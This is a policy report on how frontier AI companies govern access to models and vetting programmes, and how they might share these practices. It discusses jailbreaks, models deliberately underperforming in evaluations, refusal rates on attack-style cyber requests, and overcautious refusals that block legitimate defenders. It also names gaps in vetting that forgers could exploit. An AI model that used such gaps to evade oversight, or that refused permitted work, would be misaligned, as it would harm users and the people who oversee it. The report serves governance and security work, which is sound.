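# Sharing good practice in AI model access between frontier companies and across countries

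## What model access governance is and why its methods would be shared

Model access governance is the set of decisions about who may use which parts of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in what way and under what conditions. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, make these decisions whenever they release a new model. They decide whether anyone with a browser may use it, whether security researchers get a version with fewer restrictions, and whether outsiders may download a copy. Much of this work is new, and each company has largely had to invent its own methods. Companies and governments might govern access better by learning from one another.

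The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines five technical terms that recur in this report. A model's weights are numbers learned in training that largely determine its output; anyone with a copy and the necessary computers can run the model without the company. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model, which can stay on the company's own machines. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular task. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop the model from causing harm, such as a filter on its answers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past safeguards.

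### Parts, styles and groups

The position paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access down into three elements. The first is the model aspect, the part of the model being accessed: the weights, the code, the training data or the outputs. The second is the access style, a way of using or inspecting that part, such as querying the model, fine-tuning it or modifying its weights. The third is the access group, a class of people or bodies that the developer treats alike, such as its own staff, governments, trusted auditors, researchers or the public. Access governance means deciding which groups get which styles of access to which parts, and under what circumstances.

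Take an invented model, Larch, that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its developer might settle on something like this:

| Access group | Chat and ordinary API | API with some safeguards lifted | Fine-tuning on the company's servers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vetted security firms | Yes | Yes, with identity checks and logging | No | No |
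| Outside evaluators (independent bodies that test the model for dangers) | Yes | Yes, during testing | Yes, during testing | No |
| Government AI security institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inspection on site, no copy |

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed a grid much like this one, except that each cell records how strong the evidence is that a given group could safely have a given style of access. Such an entry is more useful to another company than a yes or no. A competitor that reads "no fine-tuning for security firms" learns what Larch's developer decided, but the test results behind that entry would help it decide what access to allow to its own, different model.

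The styles in such a grid are not fully separate, since a user can sometimes extract information about one part of a model by querying another. Permission to use a model also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates what a developer makes available from what people can actually work with, using the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published. Running it locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 upfront, excluding servers, so a university group without that money was free to use the model but could not run it locally.

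### Too loose and too tight

Larch's developer could give too much access. Kembery and colleagues see three dangers in this. Extra access can make safeguards easier to break. Once the weights are out, copies spread and nobody can recall them. The developer also loses track of who is using the model and for what, so a decision meant to promote openness can leave everyone knowing less.

Excessive caution also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. People can't build useful applications that depend on the withheld access. Power over the technology becomes concentrated among a few people. A ban on fine-tuning, for instance, most disadvantages speakers of languages that the model handles badly. Safety research also slows down. Kembery and colleagues argue that if today's models are fairly safe and tomorrow's are not, now is the time to let researchers look inside them.

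A company can make both mistakes at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them as releasing every gain in capability without restrictions, and restricting weak systems because of worry about the strongest ones. It proposes narrowing access as capability and potential harm rise. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves open the hard question of how to decide which level of access suits a particular model and group of users.

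Companies and countries have reason to care about each other's access decisions because, Kembery and colleagues argue, a poor decision made anywhere creates risks everywhere. The argument is strongest for model weights. Once a developer publishes them, people in any country can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can quickly close an attacker's account, although the attacker may still do damage abroad. Kembery and colleagues also raise the possibility that attackers could use an older, unsecured model to jailbreak a newer one, so that one developer's mistake weakens another's defences. They concede that work on access still relies more on theoretical risks and benefits than on data.

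The argument does have some force, because advanced models with downloadable weights tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whatever a careful company achieves by restricting Larch, someone else may soon make a similar decision about a similar model.

### What the 2024 paper asked for

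Kembery and colleagues made recommendations to evaluation organisations, companies, governments and international bodies, each with a timetable. Within six months, companies were to extend their safety tests to different access styles and commit in advance to offering certain styles only after an appropriate decision-making body had judged the risk low. Within twelve months, they were to publish full access policies, with criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model at all. From eighteen months on, they were to support continuing research into the effects of different kinds of access.

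International bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD were given a longer timeline. In the first twelve months, they were to host discussions aimed at consensus among member states. By twenty-four months, they were to use those discussions to encourage states to require good access practice from companies in their jurisdictions. From thirty-six months, the aim was shared commitments, perhaps including a division of labour in testing new models and agreements that states could verify.

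Counted from December 2024, all the company dates have now come round, and the second of the international ones falls this month.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

Developers were making such choices well before 2024. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned values, including its weights), but did not release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. It acknowledged that it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

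In May OpenAI structured the experiment as a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and pausing after each to see what people did with it. Partners in AI and security research received the larger versions early. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though one partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another partner's survey found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, which inclined OpenAI towards release.

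Other developers had published larger models in the meantime, which removed much of the point of holding GPT-2 back. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give future developers a worked example. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples from within AI" and would have to generate them itself. This was an early form of practice sharing, in which a company published its method, reasons and results so that others could use them. The Allen Institute for AI also released its own language model, Grover, in stages, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, wondered whether GPT-2 had deserved the fanfare.

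The GPT-2 case is weak evidence that staging works, because the absence of misuse is equally consistent with the pauses having bought useful time and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a later attempt, in which Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later. A staged release depends on the security around it, and other companies would want to hear about such problems from the company that had them.

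*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) identifies a deeper problem with the GPT-2 approach. Publishing some versions of a model and withholding others controls what information people have, but no amount of information permits only the good uses of a technology that also has bad ones. Anyone with enough information to run the model can use it for any purpose, and the developer can't take the information back or stop them from passing it on.

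Shevlane proposed instead that developers let people use a model as a tool without giving them what they would need to copy it. The model stays on the developer's servers. One set of controls governs who may use it and for what, and a second stops users from altering or reproducing the model to get around those limits. Shevlane's example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest, such as social media posts, case by case. It could watch for violations, cut off offenders and change the rules as it learned.

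Shevlane accepted the objection that this gives the developer a great deal of power, but said that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. One suggestion was a central repository where experts would make consistent access decisions for many developers' models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access.

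Companies have built their own schemes for controlling access to their models. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both limited new models to small groups of trusted partners, and the US government approved OpenAI's customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

### The case for sharing

Structured access gave developers more decisions to make. They must define a trusted customer, choose what to log and decide when to cut a user off. Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as one. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programmes for academics in September 2026. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted and seven reported no measure of use or results. The sample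 is small and covers only published terms, but it suggests that programmes specify eligibility more carefully than what happens after access is granted.

Kembery and Reed argued briefly that some companies may already govern access well, and that spreading best practice between companies and around the world might encourage the rest to do the same. They offered no evidence for this. They also gave three reasons why companies might make bad decisions about access: they are uncertain about the risks, they lack procedures, and their commercial incentives may favour wider access than is safe. Sharing methods can help with the first two but seems unlikely to do much about the third, because a company that knows how to vet its customers may still prefer to have more of them.

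### Four kinds of coordination

"Sharing" can mean several different things. Suppose Larch's developer discovers that one of its vetted security firms has been reselling its access to strangers. The developer could explain to other companies how it checks its customers, why the check failed and what it has changed, which is practice sharing. It could pass on the reseller's details and the pattern of suspicious requests so that others can look for them, which is threat sharing. It could notify a government authority, which is incident reporting. Or it could make an agreement with its competitors that none of them will sell to resellers.

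The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the non-profit body through which six large US developers exchange safety information, explains why it matters to keep some of these apart. Information sharing is ongoing, runs in several directions and serves collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting follows a specific event, within a set period, and typically runs one way, from industry to an authority that needs to oversee it. The Frontier Model Forum warns against letting the first set off the second. If describing a near miss to other companies created a duty to report it, companies would describe fewer near misses. (The brief also covers incident response, the work of containing an incident once someone has found it.)

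An exchange has reason to separate practice sharing from threat sharing, though the brief puts them under one heading. The agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and a method for vetting customers doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Threat sharing also needs more secrecy, because details of a working jailbreak are dangerous in the wrong hands, while a company can often publish how it makes decisions with little harm. In the terms of *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the company would be releasing governance information rather than capability information.

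The Forum's scheme does not include agreements between rivals, which raise the hardest legal questions. Access decisions are also commercial decisions about whom to supply, with what and on which terms. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on restraints that harm competition, and a joint refusal to serve a class of customers limits what those customers can buy, even when the motive is safety. When companies only share practices, each is free to ignore a method it hears about. The difference between sharing and agreeing may be hard to maintain in a meeting. Larch's developer is describing a method if it tells competitors how it vetted customers last year. But if it tells them which customers it plans to turn away next month, and they then do the same, a competition authority may suspect an agreement even though nobody signed one.

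## How companies now vet customers and outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed rules on who may use their models for advanced cybersecurity work. The same request to find software flaws can come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them, so safeguards that stop attackers also stop some defenders. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

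Each company runs a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. The restricted and public versions may differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted model of that name and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted users can work without some of them.

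### From a chosen group to an application form

Anthropic started with organisations it had selected itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly what it had learned within 90 days. Partners were to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could.

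On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The original partners had by then found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That number is good evidence that the model was useful to them, but judging the vetting would require figures on misuse, leaks and refused applicants.

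OpenAI began with an automated identity check that anyone could attempt. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber with this check in February 2026, then added tiers in April for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned in April to reach thousands of vetted defenders. OpenAI now offers this access under the name Daybreak, which has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since 10 August.

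A company can closely supervise a few dozen well-known organisations, but not the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need such tools. Automated identity checks can handle those numbers, but they reveal little about what a person intends to do.

Anthropic has since moved towards having customers apply for access. In July, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described the company's Cyber Verification Program, which was already running, was free and covered Opus and Sonnet models. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos-class access would follow. On 6 October, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and began moving Glasswing's members into Specialized Access.

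Google did something similar on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it offered its experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, free to selected organisations and researchers who applied.

### What an applicant goes through

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report how it did so, applies to both companies.

The firm first has to find the right tier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reserves Red Team Access for organisations whose work includes authorised attacks. Defense Access, which is also open to individuals, covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. At OpenAI, the firm would want Daybreak Red. In August, OpenAI described both its tiers as available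 to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November it was accepting Red applications only from organisations.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to verify identity, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The person applying shows a physical government photo ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. A firm also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them, for instance to review an appeal, without keeping copies. Other companies could use the same arrangement to check passports without storing them.

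Anthropic then wants proof that the firm does what it claims to do. An established firm needs one item from a list that includes a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, and a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify, but it needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
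- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough evidence. OpenAI describes its criteria more loosely. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and it may ask about the organisation's capabilities and planned work. A competitor could copy Anthropic's list as it stands, but to copy OpenAI's approach it would have to ask how OpenAI's reviewers apply these factors.

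The firm must also secure its own systems, since an attacker who stole its login would gain its access. For Red Team Access, it attests to using phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic caps the tier at 75 users, and if the firm exceeds the cap in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. Defense Access has lighter requirements, but from 15 December it too will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect to a model.

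OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set a deadline of 1 September, while an OpenAI help page gives existing users until 1 October.

### What approval unlocks

Approval gets customers different things at the two companies. Anthropic offers the same models in all three of its tiers and adjusts their safeguards, while OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the choice of models. Anthropic forbids certain activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference.

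OpenAI's August figures show why this matters. Two layers stood between a user and an answer: filters around the model, and the model's own training to refuse some requests. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. On an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack, the models completed these shares:

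| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue was almost the same as public access. The test covered only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helped with the everyday defence OpenAI recommends it for. It also measured how often the models responded, which is a poor guide to how much harm or good the responses could do. Still, a company that copied OpenAI's practice of removing the filters for vetted users would get very different results depending on how it had trained its model.

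The contents of a tier also change. By late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval on top of Red. So a description of "Daybreak Blue" written in August was out of date within four months, even though the name stayed the same.

OpenAI leaves the reduced safeguards off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then also has to switch them on for a request. Anthropic asks administrators to assign its programme to a workspace or a role, except on smaller plans, where it applies automatically to every user. Both methods let an organisation limit the damage if one employee's account is compromised.

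Our penetration testers still can't use either model for clients. Anthropic's first approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. Each service for clients needs a further approval, usually as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. OpenAI does not allow firms to use Daybreak for customers' work and directs those that want to do such work to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare among the partners, who keep control of the model and do not pass access on to their customers. These rules address the problem Larch's developer had with the firm that resold its access by making the limit on resale explicit, though a dishonest customer could still break it.

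### Monitoring, refusals and lost access

Anthropic requires users of the programme to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations that are already exempt from storage can keep that exemption for internal use, and Anthropic plans a system in which eligible customers hold the data in their own cloud. It limits the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings. Another company that sells its models through cloud providers would need to check whether each provider supports this review before promising the same monitoring everywhere.

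Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt an OpenAI customer from data storage. An exemption is a separate arrangement, and a customer that has one must set up a further safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

If Anthropic turns the firm down, the firm can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Users whose accounts it has banned can appeal. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic also explained why it might refuse an organisation. It considered whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and took more care with organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The later version, which covers Mythos 5.2, omits this explanation. The other changes concerned decision times. A single target of seven business days became two days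 for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, with a warning that Red Team Access decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

OpenAI's users have described a harsher process. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply that appears to come from support staff told a user that they could not retry or appeal verification, and that staff could neither override nor explain the result. Later, a technical fault removed some users' access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI apologised for "our error" and invited those users to reapply, but they had to meet current requirements and approval was not guaranteed. One of them wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had held approved access for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and were found ineligible. Support reportedly could not restore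 the earlier result.

That last story comes from a single user, but OpenAI's own notice confirms both the fault and the lack of a guarantee. The case is useful to other companies because the fix is simple to describe. A company can keep a record of each approval so that staff can restore it when the system fails.

Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. Customers approved for Anthropic's cyber programme are still subject to its biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists, and had enrolled the first participants. At the time, its public Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because of the risk of misuse. By November, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

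The table below compares the three cybersecurity schemes. "Not stated" means the information does not appear in Anthropic's two announcements, for Glasswing, or on the company's main help page, for each current programme.

| | Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (late 2026) | OpenAI's Daybreak (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Anthropic chose organisations | Application | Application |
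| Tiers | One | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Open-source maintainers could apply through another scheme | Defense only | Blue only |
| Number admitted | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Not stated | Not stated |
| Proof of security work | Not stated | Listed in detail for Red Team Access | General factors |
| Users per organisation | Not stated | No default limit, 75 or 25, by tier | Not stated |
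| Time to decide | Not stated | Two days, two weeks or no target, by tier | Not stated |
| Work for clients | Not stated | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |
| Share of applicants refused | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misuse by approved users | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows would help another company most. Without them, that company can copy a rule but can't tell whether the rule keeps out attackers or how many honest applicants it turns away.

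### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

Unlike customers, outside evaluators have to find out what a model can do when its safeguards fail, and sometimes they need to examine its internal workings. Companies have mostly agreed terms with each evaluator separately, so even the names for levels of access vary.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of external access, partly to make the EU's call for "appropriate" access more specific. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

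| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When they suggest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send queries and read outputs and reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
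| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune freely, change how the model picks words, see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing | Also full internal test reports, details of the training data and safety datasets | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, releases that depend on the results, or cases where technical tools can protect the company's secrets |

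Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, which would happen often across millions of users. An evaluator who can only send queries, and tries 500 times, has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 500 is about 0.61). An evaluator with second-level access, who can see the probabilities, can calculate how likely that answer is from far fewer attempts.

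At the third level, evaluators can run tests that queries cannot replace. They can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or alter its internal states to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried this on a proprietary model, so the evidence for its value comes from models with public weights.

Evaluators with more access also have more information they could leak. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design, and a list of weak points in its filters would help an attacker. An evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's secrets to the next. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, signing confidentiality agreements and giving evaluators temporary accounts.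 They consider the second level of access "clearly within reach" today. Because they worked from public documents, they may have missed arrangements that companies keep private.

### Short tests and thin information

Even the first level's 20 business days would give evaluators much more time than they had in some recent tests. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with the model in 2025. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. A weak result might then mean that the model is safe or that the evaluators ran out of time.

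Evaluators also have trouble interpreting what they find. OpenAI told METR, another evaluation organisation, that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was informative, but METR couldn't check it against those results. The UK government described a similar problem across AI assurance in September 2025, writing that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need".

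Companies set short deadlines because longer tests take up staff time and may delay a release. Developers also often keep changing a model in its final weeks, so evaluators who start early may test something different from what the public gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unable to give more time could partly make up for it with deeper access or better information. They add that this has limits because evaluators need time to use whatever else they receive.

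### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, examined the same problem from a security perspective. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators of proprietary models but not government regulators.

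Its centre is a matrix with kinds of access down the side and kinds of risk along the top. A rating of high means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. Medium means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and low that it contributes little. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the agreement |
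|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run it | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A company can use the matrix to ask which risks an evaluator's access would create, as well as whether the evaluator is trustworthy. If the evaluator only needs to send queries, the discovery and spread of jailbreaks is a bigger worry than theft of the weights, so an agreement on how to report jailbreaks matters more than a guarded room. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, but stress that every kind carries some risk.

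The proposed conditions for access are technical, procedural and contractual. To guard against theft, for example, the developer would keep the weights in hardware that isolates them from the rest of the machine, both sides would log and review sessions, and the contract would require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. To stop access from outlasting the agreement, the developer would make logins expire automatically, and both sides would work through a checklist at the end. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about newly discovered dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and the contract would protect good-faith research from legal liability.

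The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and most of their real-world examples don't involve model evaluation. One example comes close: Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. The proposed controls also have no entry for tampering, although it gets the highest rating for anyone who can change a model's internals. The only related control is a suggestion, listed under jailbreaks, that developers isolate fine-tuning.

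Hurel and colleagues adopt the three access levels (AL1 to AL3) from Charnock and colleagues and recommend that the field agree on shared terms, but they define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues include the model's full reasoning and its system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues move both to AL2. Hurel and colleagues also include reading the weights in AL3, a permission that Charnock and colleagues do not list. Two companies that both reported giving evaluators "AL1 access" could therefore have given them quite different things. Until the definitions settle, a company describing its practice should list the actual permissions next to the label.

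Companies could also apply lessons from their customer programmes to evaluator access. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators' logins expire automatically, and Anthropic already sets a similar seven-day limit on API keys for some vetted customers. A company that has run such a limit for thousands of users knows how often it interrupts legitimate work, and that knowledge would help evaluators.

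### A template for recording a practice

To adopt another company's practice, a company needs to know more than the rule, but public pages mostly give only the rule. For example, an entry for Anthropic's Red Team Access based only on its help page would have a long list of required documents, a two-week target for decisions, and almost nothing under evidence or known failures.

The template below fits on one page. The invented example continues the story of Larch and the reselling firm. It describes kinds of customers and past events but leaves out customers' names and future plans. The date matters because rules can change within weeks, as both companies' pages show.

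| Field | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and date | A short name, the version, and the period in which it applied | Named users for vetted security firms, version 2, March to August 2026 |
| Aim | The harm to prevent and the legitimate use to protect | Stop firms from passing access to outsiders, while their own testers keep working without interruption |
| Rule | Who gets which kind of access to which part of the model; the conditions; who decides; how access ends | Firms with a checked business registration may use the API with some safeguards lifted. Each names up to 20 users. Logins expire every seven days. Two reviewers approve each firm, and either can suspend it |
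| Evidence | Applications, approvals, wrongful refusals, misuse found, and any comparison with an earlier rule | 48 applications and 31 approvals. Three refused firms later proved legitimate. One case of resale in six months, against two in the six months before; too few to show that the rule caused the drop |
| Cost | Staff time, delay for applicants, tools, and legitimate work lost | About five staff hours per application and nine days' wait. Four firms complained that logins expired during a test |
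| Known failures | What went wrong, how the company noticed, what it changed, and what remains unsolved | One firm let outsiders use a named tester's account. The developer noticed after 19 days, when requests arrived from two countries at once. It now checks for this daily, but would still miss outsiders working from the firm's own office |

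## Choosing what to share, and why companies hold back

A company that has filled in such a record must then decide who may read it. Larch's developer could publish its list of required documents online, as Anthropic does with its own. But in the last line of the record, the developer acknowledges that the daily check would miss outsiders working from the firm's own office. A dishonest firm could use that information to resell access unnoticed.

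Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considered a similar problem for the information that companies hold before they train a model. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to tell the public how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit to society justified. They would still give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the details they kept from the public. For each of eight kinds of information, Belfield asked who would benefit from it and what sharing it might reveal.

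For some kinds of information, it is fairly easy to decide who should see them. A company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government which security level it has reached and how. Belfield would have companies publish which outside evaluators they have hired, with what resources and for how many weeks, since they tend to reveal this after training anyway. Other companies could then try to match the best terms. Training dates are harder, because publishing them helps schools and job centres prepare but also gives competitors a hint of when a product will come out. For five of the eight kinds, Belfield sets out the considerations on each side and leaves others to weigh them.

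Belfield also expects the burden to be small because companies already have the information. This is less certain for vetting, since a company knows its own rules but may never have measured how often they fail.

Kembery and Reed suggest writing an access policy at three lengths: a full document for staff, a medium-length summary for the public and a short memo that busy government decision-makers can use. Belfield would instead give a government more detail than the public gets. A company could do both by attaching the details to the memo. It would still need a version for competitors. Belfield warns that private sharing between competitors may raise competition concerns, and suggests sharing only what is necessary or going through a third party or a government process.

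### A procedure for sorting

The procedure below adapts Belfield's approach to access decisions. It has four possible outcomes: publish the item, share it among companies, tell only a government, or keep it private.

1. Split the record into the smallest items that make sense alone. "Our vetting process" is too big to sort, but "we ask for a business registration" is about right.
2. Put each item through the four tests in the table.
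3. If an item fails, try changing it. Remove names, round the numbers, wait six months, or combine the figures with other companies' figures. Then test it again.
4. Give the item to the widest audience that the tests still allow, provided that audience can use it. If only a government could receive it, and no official would do anything with it, keep it.

| Test | Question | If the answer is yes |
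|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Would this help someone get in dishonestly or hide misuse? | Don't publish it. Companies that face the same attackers may receive it if they can keep it secure |
| Trade secrets | Does this reveal know-how that is valuable because competitors lack it? | Keep it from competitors. A government may see it in confidence |
| Customers' privacy | Could a reader identify an applicant, a customer or one of their staff? | Remove the identifying details. If the item is useless without them, keep it unless the law requires disclosure |
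| Commercial sensitivity | Would competitors learn about prices, demand, particular customers or future plans? | Keep it from competitors, or have a third party combine several companies' figures. A government may see it in confidence |

Trade secrets and commercially sensitive information overlap, but they cause different problems. A competitor that learns how Larch's developer trained its misuse filter can copy the filter. If it learns how many security firms are waiting for approval, it can adjust its prices, even though it has nothing to copy.

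Companies will be tempted to withhold every item as commercially sensitive, since nearly any fact about a business is of some interest to its competitors. Requiring a written reason for each item withheld on these grounds would help. So would a second opinion from someone outside the sales and legal departments, because whoever releases an item gets the blame if it causes harm, but few people notice the harm from withholding one.

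### Sorting one vetting programme

Applied to the programme for security firms that use Larch, the procedure gives these results:

| Item | Tests it fails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria: the documents that applicants must supply | None seriously | Publish |
| Criteria: how reviewers check the documents | Help to attackers | Share among companies |
| Error rates: legitimate applicants refused | None, as a percentage for a past period | Publish |
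| Error rates: malicious applicants admitted | Help to attackers | Share among companies |
| Detection signals | Help to attackers | Share among companies |
| Names of refused applicants | Privacy and commercial sensitivity | Keep |

Publishing the criteria helps forgers a little by showing them what to forge, but it helps honest applicants much more, because they can see whether applying is worthwhile and prepare their documents. Publishing how reviewers check those documents is riskier. If a forger knows that reviewers telephone the client named in a reference, the forger will arrange for someone to answer.

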